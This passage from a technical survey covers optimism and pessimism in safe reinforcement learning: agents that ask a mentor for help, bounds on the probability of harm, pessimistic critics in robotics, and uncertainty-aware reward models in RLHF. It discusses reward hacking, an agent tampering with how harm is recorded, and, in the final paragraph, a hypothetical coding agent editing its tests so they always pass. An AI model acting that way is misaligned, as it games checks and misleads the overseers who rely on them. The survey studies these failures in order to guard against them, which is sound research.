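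In the modified example, such an advisor would sometimes play B under hypothesis 1 and never under hypothesis 2, so an agent that draws hypothesis 1 delegates to the advisor. If the advisor plays B even once, the agent learns that B is safe. If the advisor would play B 10% of the time under hypothesis 1 but has played A 44 times in a row, the probability of hypothesis 1 falls from 50% to below 1%, and the agent learns to avoid the trap without anyone entering it.

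The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so that one unlikely hypothesis can't keep it delegating forever. This could remove the true hypothesis, so the protection isn't absolute. If the effective length of the run is *n* = 1/(1 − γ), the total regret is of order *n* to the power ¾ and the number of delegations is of order *n* to the power ¼. A run 10,000 times as long therefore needs only about ten times as many delegations, and the average loss per step is a tenth as large.

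This regret is relative to the best policy, not just the advisor's, so the result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's. But the theorem covers only finite lists of environments with finitely many states, and the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound is vacuous until *n* exceeds roughly 28 million, even if its unspecified constant is only 1.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

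In practice, an agent rarely sees the same state twice, so it has to decide whether a new state is similar enough to one it knows. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this problem without Bayesian inference. In each round, the agent sees an input, then either acts or asks a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of the payoffs. It never observes these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

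Their main assumption, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor recommends for one input is almost as good for a similar one. If *x* and *x*′ are two inputs, π the mentor's policy and μ the payoff,

$$
\big|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert
$$

For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot.

This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues divide the range of inputs into small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to work out the correct action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and *L* = 1, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times. In at least 9,000 sections it can only guess. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor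 would certainly have survived. In general, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of rounds can face almost certain catastrophe.

The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes aren't fatal. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do. Before it acts on a prediction, it looks for the most similar past input on which the mentor chose that action. If that input is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The learning algorithm makes few mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. As the run gets longer, the agent's total added risk and the share of rounds on which it asks both approach zero.

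Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a sequential task with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can. Their agent faces a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, never restarts, and knows nothing about the environment in advance. Its regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run.

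The proof reuses the earlier kind of algorithm unchanged. Because the agent never sees payoffs, the same behaviour keeps the added risk low for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. These functions include some built from the environment's transition probabilities, so the agent can't stray far from the states the mentor would visit.

The rates are slow when the agent needs many numbers to describe a situation. For *n* numbers and *T* steps, the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the agent asks the mentor on about 3% of a million steps if *n* is 1, but on more than half of them if *n* is 10. Reducing that share to 1% when *n* is 10 would take about 10⁴⁴ steps. The agent learns only from the mentor's choices, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it isn't guaranteed to improve on a mediocre mentor.

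All of this depends on recognising unfamiliar situations. The agent doesn't need to know *L* or how best to describe a state, but it needs a reliable measure of distance, because it won't ask the mentor if a dangerous state looks similar to a safe one.

### Bounding the risk of a single action

A designer can also apply pessimism across models to an existing agent from outside, by blocking actions that might be too dangerous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper bound on the true probability of harm from a proposed action. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The third predicts a 50% chance of harm, and the others predict 1%. The weighted average is about 5%, which is far too low if the third theory is true.

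If the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the designer can pick the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. In this example, that is the third theory, which gives a bound of 50%. With enough data, the true risk is no higher than this theory's prediction, although the theorem doesn't say how much data is enough.

An agent's own experiences aren't independent samples, because its policy changes as it learns. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one that has at least a share α of the total probability of itself and the theories above it. They use the highest harm predicted by any theory they keep as the bound. The third theory has 8% out of a total of 98%, so its share is 0.082. With α = 0.1 it is dropped and the bound is 1%, while with α = 0.05 it is kept and the bound is 50%. If α is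 less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

They tested these rules on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward exceeds a threshold, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. The agent doesn't know which of 1,024 possible vectors determines the rewards. Each rule blocked actions whose estimated risk was too high. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps.

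The rule blocked few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were common. When α was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. The guarantee holds with 95% probability only if α is below 0.00005, which is so low that the agent can hardly act.

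Limiting each action's risk doesn't keep the total risk low either. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent has a 93% chance of exploding within 25 steps. This is why even a rule that used the true risks often led to explosions at a limit of 10%.

The method needs data about harm, and an agent might tamper with how others record it. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" are different theories, but they make the same predictions until the first time the record is wrong. With a small enough α, both very probably stay in the set until then. If the "harm occurred" theory counts tampering as harm, the rule can block the first attempt to tamper.

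Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as the first open problem, because a theory can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

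## Optimism and pessimism in deep reinforcement learning critics

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the blocking rules of Bengio and colleagues compare explicit hypotheses. An agent that controls a robot with neural networks usually has no explicit hypotheses to compare. It often has just two estimates of the same value, and the difference between them serves as a proxy for all its uncertainty.

### Critics and ensembles

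Many of these agents use *actor-critic* methods, which, like ATAC, pair a network that chooses actions (the *actor*) with a critic. The critic estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows the actor. The agent stores its past steps and trains both networks on samples from them. The critic learns to match a target, the observed reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate of the next state's value. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

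The winner's curse compounds in actor-critic methods, because the actor moves towards actions that the critic overrates and the critic then learns from its own inflated values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this overestimation arises under fairly basic assumptions. They also found it in two simulated robots, where the critic's average estimate was clearly higher than the rewards that followed.

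A true confidence set would contain every value function that the data haven't ruled out, which is far too many to search. Designers instead train a small ensemble of critics that start from different random weights. Ideally, the critics agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, write the resulting bounds for two critics as

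$$
Q_\beta = \mu + \beta\sigma, \qquad \mu = \tfrac12(Q_1+Q_2), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac12\lvert Q_1-Q_2\rvert
$$

A positive β gives an optimistic estimate and a negative β a pessimistic one. If the two critics' estimates for an action are 10 and 14, then μ is 12 and σ is 2. Setting β to −1 gives 10, the smaller of the two estimates, and setting it to 1 gives 14.

### Taking the smaller estimate

TD3, the algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, trains both critics towards a target that uses the smaller estimate:

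$$
y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big)
$$

With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and next-state estimates of 10 and 14, using the lower estimate gives a target of 10.9, while using the average gives 12.88. Using the lower estimate may underestimate values, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider that much less harmful than overestimating them. The actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates mostly don't spread to other states.

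They tested the rule by removing it and leaving the rest of TD3 unchanged. The table gives average returns over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Pessimism made a large difference on three robots and almost none on the fourth. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the other standard method of the period, uses the same minimum.

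### Optimistic exploration with a pessimistic critic

Underestimates can do harm because, if the actor avoids an underrated action, the agent collects no data that could correct the estimate. Ciosek and colleagues call this *pessimistic underexploration*. When the lower bound has a false peak, the actor concentrates its choices around the peak and rarely samples the actions that would reveal the error. If the actor follows an upper bound instead, it samples the actions at a false peak and the new data correct the bound, as in UCB.

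Their algorithm, OAC, therefore still trains the critics and the actor on lower bounds, but uses an upper bound to explore. When the agent acts, it shifts the centre of the actor's action distribution towards actions with a higher upper bound. A limit on the KL divergence keeps the shifted distribution close to the original. The upper bound can affect the critics only through the data the agent collects, so it can't inflate their targets directly.

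Tuning on four robots gave β = 4.66 for exploration and −3.65 for the actor's updates. If the two critics estimate an action's value at 10 and 14, the agent uses 21.3 when exploring and 4.7 when updating the actor. On a fifth robot, Humanoid, which Ciosek and colleagues had left out of the tuning, OAC scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586 when both algorithms did more training per step. They also tried shifting exploration towards actions with a higher lower bound rather than a higher upper bound. This did worse on Humanoid but about as well, or only slightly worse, on the other robots, so optimism mattered mainly on the hardest task.

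### Choosing the degree of optimism

Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the best degree of optimism differs between tasks and changes during training, so no fixed β suits every task. Their method, TOP, uses a bandit algorithm to choose β. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes the bandit as having two arms, β = −1 and β = 0, with the chosen value applied to both the critics and the actor. The "optimistic" arm, β = 0, therefore just averages the critics' estimates.

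The bandit learns only from the total reward of each finished episode, which limits how many settings it can compare. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that on Humanoid the bandit soon chose pessimism every time, because the average made learning unstable. Moderate pessimism worked better on Walker and Ant, but the bandit did not find it. The paper's method, GPL, estimates the critic's current bias and adjusts β after every training step.

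Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, went further than OAC and trained two separate actors. The optimistic actor only collects data. The pessimistic actor supplies the actions for the critic's targets and is the one they evaluate. The algorithm adjusts its optimism automatically to keep the two actors a set distance apart, so that the critics don't have to learn from data too unlike the pessimistic actor's behaviour. Across 30 tasks it learned faster and reached higher returns than the methods they compared it with. A similar algorithm in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization* (2023) improved performance in 14 of 18 settings. (RH-UCRL divides the work in much the same way.)

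Nauman and Cygan also show how a pessimistic critic's caution accumulates, since the critic deducts the discounted sum of all future disagreements from an action's value. If σ is 0.1 at every later step and γ = 0.99, the total deduction is about 10. They interpret this as approximately what an agent with an exponential utility function would do. This is the entropic risk from the robust planning section, applied to disagreement between critics instead of chance. The match is loose because the deduction in their theorem is a multiple of the variance, while in TD3 it is the standard deviation.

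In all these methods, σ is supposed to measure uncertainty that more data can remove. Kobayashi (2024), in *DROP*, trains an ensemble of critics that respond differently to prediction errors. When an outcome exceeds an optimistic critic's estimate by δ, the critic changes its estimate in proportion to (e^(βδ) − 1)/β. With β = 1, an error of +1 has a weight of 1.72 and an error of −1 has a weight of 0.63. Pessimistic critics do the reverse, and the actor follows the median. DROP learned every task in the tests and performed about as well as leading methods. But its critics' optimism also applies to chance. If a reward is 0 or 1 with equal odds, the critic with β = 1 settles on 0.62 instead of 0.5, however much data it receives.

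### The case against default pessimism

By 2024, taking the smaller of two estimates was standard practice. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested whether agents still needed it once designers stabilised the networks by other means. They combined three kinds of change to SAC:

- a pessimistic critic, using TD3's minimum, TOP or GPL;
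- a general method for regularising networks, such as *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network so that they can't grow without limit;
- a method for keeping networks able to learn, such as *resets*, which periodically restart them from random weights but keep the stored data.

Each kind had three options and could also be absent, which gave 64 designs. They ran every design ten times on each of 14 tasks at each of two training intensities, for a total of nearly 18,000 runs. Half the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, which mostly tests locomotion, and half from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects.

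Agents with layer normalisation or resets generally did better without a pessimistic critic. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. High overestimation was associated with low returns on most tasks, so TD3 addressed a real problem, but pessimism was not the best remedy. GPL, which did better than TOP in its own paper, was the least reliable of the three pessimistic methods.

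The results also varied widely by task. TOP remained useful on the DeepMind tasks. TD3's minimum improved performance on locomotion overall but reduced it significantly on MetaWorld. It also reduced performance on two of the locomotion tasks, and neither resets nor layer normalisation made up for the loss on one of them, Hopper Hop. In a small test with camera images, layer normalisation and resets didn't reliably help, so the case for replacing pessimism with them is weaker there.

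*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm, BRO, on these findings. Its critic is about seven times the usual size, with layer normalisation, resets and a penalty on large weights. BRO trains on the average of two critics, so its learning is neutral, and it explores with a separate optimistic actor. The table shows scores after a million steps on 40 tasks, where 1 is the best possible.

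| Method | All 40 tasks | DeepMind Control | MetaWorld | MyoSuite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 0.945 | 0.836 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.775 |
| SR-SAC | 0.595 | 0.487 | 0.769 | 0.538 |
| SAC | 0.316 | 0.391 | 0.303 | 0.276 |
| TD3 | 0.294 | 0.381 | 0.250 | 0.256 |

MyoSuite simulates human muscles, TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model, and SR-SAC is SAC with resets and many more updates per step. BRO differs from SAC and TD3 in too many ways for the table to show how much pessimism hurts performance. Tests on ten of the tasks give better evidence because the researchers changed one component at a time. Restoring the minimum was one of the three most damaging changes, along with shrinking the critic and reducing the number of updates. Optimistic exploration improved performance by about 10%, but it no longer helped when the critic had 26 million parameters, five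 times the default size.

Regularisation seems to make the neutral critic safe to use. On the hardest tasks, which involve a simulated dog, BRO's critic estimated an average value of 58 and the agent's final return was 764. When a plain network replaced that critic's network, the average value rose to 120,000 and the return fell to 167. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no discounted total can exceed 100.

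The two 2024 studies and the two-actor algorithm share authors, and the ten tasks used to develop BRO are among the 40 in its final test. More recently, Sukhija and colleagues added their optimistic bonus to MBPO, a model-based method, and got the best returns on every state-based task they tried, including those with humanoid robots. Those tests compare optimistic agents with greedy ones, so they support optimistic exploration but don't show whether critics should be pessimistic.

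### When the critics agree and are wrong

Even at its best, the smaller of two estimates is a weak lower bound. If each critic's error is normally distributed around zero and the errors are independent, both critics overestimate the value a quarter of the time, which makes the lower bound too high. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.9, this happens 43% of the time. The larger estimate, as an upper bound, is too low equally often. In the 10,000-round bandit example, by contrast, UCB's bonus fell short at most once in 100 million times.

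The two critics' errors are likely to be correlated. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their critics aren't independent, because both learn from the same stored data and targets. OAC's critics also share a target. If that target is wrong, training pushes both critics toward the same wrong value.

Raising β doesn't help where the critics agree. Suppose both value an unfamiliar manoeuvre at 10, so that σ is zero and every bound is 10. Pessimism then won't make the agent avoid the manoeuvre even if it would wreck the robot, and optimism won't make the agent choose it over an action valued at 12 even if it is really worth 30. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found this kind of false confidence in regions between clusters of data.

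The studies of overestimation don't test for this. Fujimoto and colleagues averaged the critic's error over states from the agent's own stored experience, and Nauman and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with returns from running the current policy. A critic can be accurate on average in familiar states and still give useless bounds elsewhere. OAC's multipliers don't provide the missing evidence either, because they were tuned for return and don't correspond to any stated level of confidence.

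### What the benchmarks measure

The scores above measure how well the agent performs a task after training, usually in fresh test episodes, not how often it failed while learning. A MetaWorld episode lasts 200 steps, so a million steps give the agent 5,000 fresh starts. An agent that hits the table with the arm in its first 1,000 episodes and then masters the task gets the same final score as one that masters it without ever hitting the table. OAC's limit on exploration makes catastrophic actions less likely, but its purpose is narrower than safety. It is meant to keep such actions from ending the episode and stopping the agent from learning more in it.

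The way researchers combine runs also hides some failures. BRO's scores are *interquartile means*, which discard the best and worst quarters of the results and average the rest. This makes comparisons less sensitive to a few unusual runs, but a method that failed completely in a fifth of its runs could score as high as one that always succeeded.

For simulators that restart after every failure, the evidence supports using a well-regularised critic without automatic pessimism, and testing the choice on each kind of task. It doesn't show that the same agent would be safe on a robot that can break, or that restoring the minimum would protect the robot, because a pessimistic critic penalises disagreement between critics rather than damage. An agent that has crashed many times can predict the result accurately, so its critics may agree almost perfectly about a crash, in which case pessimism barely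 lowers the crash's estimated value.

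## Language models trained on learned rewards

The robots in the previous section got their rewards from a simulator. Nobody has a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers train a second network to predict which answers people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. The developers then train the language model π to maximise

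$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})
$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the *reference model* π_ref is the language model before this step. The KL penalty, a relative of the limits in trust-region methods, keeps the new model close to the old one.

The reward model was trained on only some kinds of answers, and it overrates some of the others. Training a language model to score highly steers it towards those overrated answers, which is the winner's curse again. Researchers call the result *reward hacking* or over-optimisation. It also happens without any training in *best-of-N* sampling, where a program samples *N* answers and returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with a small Llama model on school maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then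 fell as *N* grew, reaching 71.5% at 512 samples per problem.

Each candidate reward function is a hypothesis in the sense of the earlier sections. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that only the reward is uncertain, because writing a word always leads to the same next state, the text so far plus that word. The designer therefore has no ambiguity set to plan for and only has to choose between optimism and pessimism across reward functions.

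### One formula with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use one formula for both attitudes. Their method, VPO, picks the reward function

$$
\hat r \in \arg\max_{r}\;\big[\log \Pr(\text{comparisons}\mid r)\;\pm\;\alpha\,J^{*}(r)\big]
$$

where *J*\*(*r*) is the highest value that any language model could achieve if *r* were the true reward. The sign is plus if the developers can collect new comparisons, and minus if the dataset is fixed. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would raise *J*\* without changing the fit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the average score of some standard set of answers at zero.

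Suppose the standard answer scores 0, and people preferred a new answer in three of four comparisons. Without the KL penalty, the ordinary estimate of the new answer's score is ln 3, or 1.10. With α = 0.5, the plus sign raises the estimate to 1.95 and the minus sign lowers it to 0.51. If people had preferred the new answer in 300 of 400 comparisons, the estimates with the same α would be 1.11 and 1.09. The extra term automatically has more effect where data are scarce, so VPO never has to calculate a margin of error, which is hard for a large network. In the theory, α grows with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the shift still shrinks, at the same rate as UCB's bonus.

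The method also works without a separate reward model, as in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In this form, the optimistic version makes the standard answers less likely, and the pessimistic version makes them more likely.

For rewards that are linear in known features, Cen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √*T* over *T* rounds of feedback, and a loss bound of order 1/√*N* from *N* fixed comparisons that cover good answers. The constants are large. With rewards of at most 1 and β = 0.1, the regret bound contains a factor of about 163,000.

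The experiments used small models from 2022 and 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. On a fixed set of science questions, DPO's accuracy fell after 1,000 training steps, while pessimistic VPO's held steady. The evidence for optimism was weaker. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat answers, optimistic VPO reached a win rate of 22.5% after one round, against 20.5% for DPO. After two more rounds, DPO had risen to 22.2% and VPO had not improved. Optimism may therefore have made learning faster without improving the final result.

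Huang, Zhan and colleagues later proved, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), that the pessimistic version can fail to match a policy that the data cover well unless the set of possible language models is convex, which it isn't for real networks. They note that a method closely related to the optimistic version keeps its guarantee without convexity.

### Pessimism over reward models

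The simplest pessimistic method trains several reward models and uses the lowest score. Its pessimism ranges only over the members of the ensemble. Other versions use the average score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are limits or approximations of

$$
\tilde r = -\beta \ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big)
$$

for *K* reward models with scores *r*ᵢ. This is the entropic risk from the robust planning section, applied to disagreement between reward models. Changing both minus signs to plus gives an optimistic version.

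Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and two score it at 0. The average is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. The formula gives 0.70 with β = 1 and 0.16 with β = 0.1. If all ten models score another answer at 0.5, a developer who uses the average will pick the first answer, while one who uses the minimum will pick the second. The variance version with β = 0.1 gives the first answer −0.09. This is lower than any of the ten scores, so it is more pessimistic than the ensemble justifies.

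In Hahami and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments, Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues largely agreed, but found that the reward models in an ensemble can share the same failures, and that using their lowest score can work worse than using the average when the ensemble is small or the models are too alike. In those cases, one mistakenly low score can rule out a good answer. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly; with five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%.

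Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, consider a much larger set, namely every reward function that their network can represent and that still fits the comparisons well. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample answers from a base model and keep the one with the highest score, as in best-of-*N*.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an answer from the reference model.
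3. At the same time, keep the reward model's predictions of the human comparisons accurate.

The third step stops the scores from becoming arbitrarily low. The reward model works much like the critic in ATAC.

Xu and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. A larger language model then judged how often each summary was better than one written by a person:

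| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on PET's gave the best result. The model trained with PET also ended up very far from the reference model, so distance alone doesn't make an answer bad. But PET beat the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points. Combining PET's reward model with the KL penalty scored 4.8 points lower than using PET alone.

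In best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. On IMDB, where the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty. The IMDB result is more convincing because the network that scored the reviews had also generated the training preferences, so its score was the true reward. Xu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward network can represent the true reward. Neither test shows how PET works with larger models.

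### Penalising distance from the reference model

The KL penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, without estimating where the reward model is wrong. It also grows slowly as an answer becomes more likely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under a chi-squared penalty, which grows in proportion to that ratio instead of its logarithm, the limit is roughly 11.

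Huang and colleagues combine both penalties in a method called χPO, which changes one line of DPO. An example based on theirs compares χPO with the KL penalty alone. Half of the reference model's answers are standard ones worth 0.5. One answer in 2,000 is of a rare type that is worthless but that the reward model scores at 1. The reward model correctly scores the rest at 0. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the rare answer 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% under χPO's penalty. A larger β improves the KL result, but even at the best setting the model gives the standard answer only 94% of the time, compared with more than 99% for χPO. In a more elaborate example, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO fails at every setting of β.

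If the reward model were right about the rare answer, χPO's caution would leave it earning about 0.50 per answer, while the KL-trained model would earn 0.98. Neither method can determine whether the reward model is right about that answer without more comparisons.

The chi-squared penalty corresponds to a specific set of hypotheses. If the reward model has a typical (root-mean-square) error of ε on the reference model's answers, the set contains every reward function that differs from the estimate by that much on those answers. Under the worst of these functions, a new policy's average reward is ε√*C* lower than the estimate, where *C* is the coverage ratio from the offline section, averaged over the new policy's own answers. If ε is 0.1 and *C* is 25, the true average reward could be 0.5 lower than the estimate. The chi-squared penalty limits *C* directly, which gives χPO the same kind of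 coverage guarantee as the pessimistic methods for fixed datasets.

This theoretical advantage barely appeared when Xu and colleagues tested χPO in their own implementation. It won 39.2% of the summary comparisons, against 38.8% for DPO, and on IMDB it scored 92.8, below DPO's 95.0.

### Choosing cautiously among sampled answers

A developer can also apply pessimism after training, when a program chooses among sampled answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the highest score with a random choice that uses the chi-squared penalty:

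1. Sample *N* answers and score them.
2. Find a threshold λ such that the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average 1.
3. Pick an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 wrongly scores 1 and all the others score 0.5. Best-of-*N* with 8,192 samples almost always returns the wrong answer. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule returns it about 0.6% of the time, however many samples the program draws. The rule protects against the same kind of reward error as χPO and has the same drawback, since it would also usually pass over a rare answer that deserved its score of 1.

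Huang and colleagues prove that this rule achieves the best possible guarantee, up to a constant, for a given average error in the reward model. They also compared it with best-of-*N* on school maths problems, using 8,192 samples and the small model Phi-3-Mini. With a weak reward model, the pessimistic rule raised accuracy by 0.9% relative to the base model, while best-of-*N* lowered it by 5.6%. With the largest reward model, best-of-*N* did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1%, compared with 12.4% for the pessimistic rule. Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant, and they chose the best β for each comparison.

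Yu and colleagues consider this rule too conservative because it penalises all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers, and its prediction error on a new answer is the penalty. Designers of exploring agents use the same kind of error as a "curiosity" bonus, so the method is an exploration bonus with its sign reversed. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples per problem:

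| Test | Reward only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty network learned only from GSM8K problems but also helped on the other two tests. On those tests, though, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. The pessimism worked mainly by choosing typical answers, which helps when typical answers are often right. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one case Yu and colleagues examined, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though it lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

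Larger penalty networks predicted the internal signals more accurately but led to lower accuracy on the maths problems, because they also predicted the signals well for unusual answers and so didn't flag those answers.

### Do language-model agents explore?

VPO's optimism affects which answers a model produces during training, when people can still correct the model. A finished model acting as an agent faces another exploration problem, because it has to learn from results within a single conversation. Bandit tests directly measure how well it does this.

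*Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave three language models arms with either helpful or misleading names. The table shows results by turn 9 in the three-arm version of the plain bandit task. Regret is normalised so that 0 means no loss.

| Model | Arms tried, helpful names | Regret | Arms tried, misleading names | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.6 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
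| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.8 | 0.13 | 2.9 | 0.27 |

Qwen and OLMo explored too little. They did very well when the names were helpful, but mostly stayed with bad arms when the names were misleading. Gemini tried nearly every arm, which slightly reduced its reward with helpful names but increased it much more with misleading ones. With five arms, Qwen still tried fewer than two on average, and its regret with misleading names ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Gemini tried between 3.0 and 4.4 of the five when the names were helpful.

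This behaviour looks like that of the min-min agent in the first section, but the language models may be trusting the arms' names instead of guarding against the worst case. The test measures only choices, so it can't separate the two explanations.

A poor score may also have causes unrelated to exploration. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tests a way to improve exploration in older models with seven or eight billion parameters, notes that a language model must express its choice in text. Its answer can be invalid or change from one attempt to the next. UCB and posterior sampling choose an arm directly, so the paper treats them as upper reference points rather than competitors.

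These results come from small and mid-sized models on short tasks where mistakes were harmless. They don't show how the strongest models explore, or whether a model that tries too few arms would also avoid dangerous actions. A model that trusts a misleading name could just as easily choose a dangerous action.

### Do uncertainty penalties stop reward hacking?

Several experiments suggest that accounting for the reward model's uncertainty helps when the task is to produce a single answer. Besides the results above, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives the reward model calibrated error margins and reduces the influence of unreliable scores during training. On three preference datasets, it reports less reward hacking and better answers than GRPO, a standard method that compares a group of answers to each prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative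 Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into the reward model and also reports less over-optimisation. Its method also tries to remove biases towards length and style, so the improvement may not be due to uncertainty alone.

The evidence for agents that take many steps is more indirect. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduced reward hacking by 93.6% in small grid worlds and also tested its method on simulated robots. Those agents aren't language models, so the result only suggests that a similar penalty might help a language model that browses the web or writes software.

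It may not carry over completely. Suppose a coding agent earns its reward when a program passes its tests, and the agent discovers that it can edit the tests so that they always pass. Reward models trained on such results would all predict a high score, so a penalty for disagreement among them would be close to zero. A KL or chi-squared penalty would still discourage the edit if the reference model rarely edits tests, but it would discourage an unusual but legitimate solution just as much. This is an inference from how the penalties work. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of penalty on a language-model agent that could edit its own tests.
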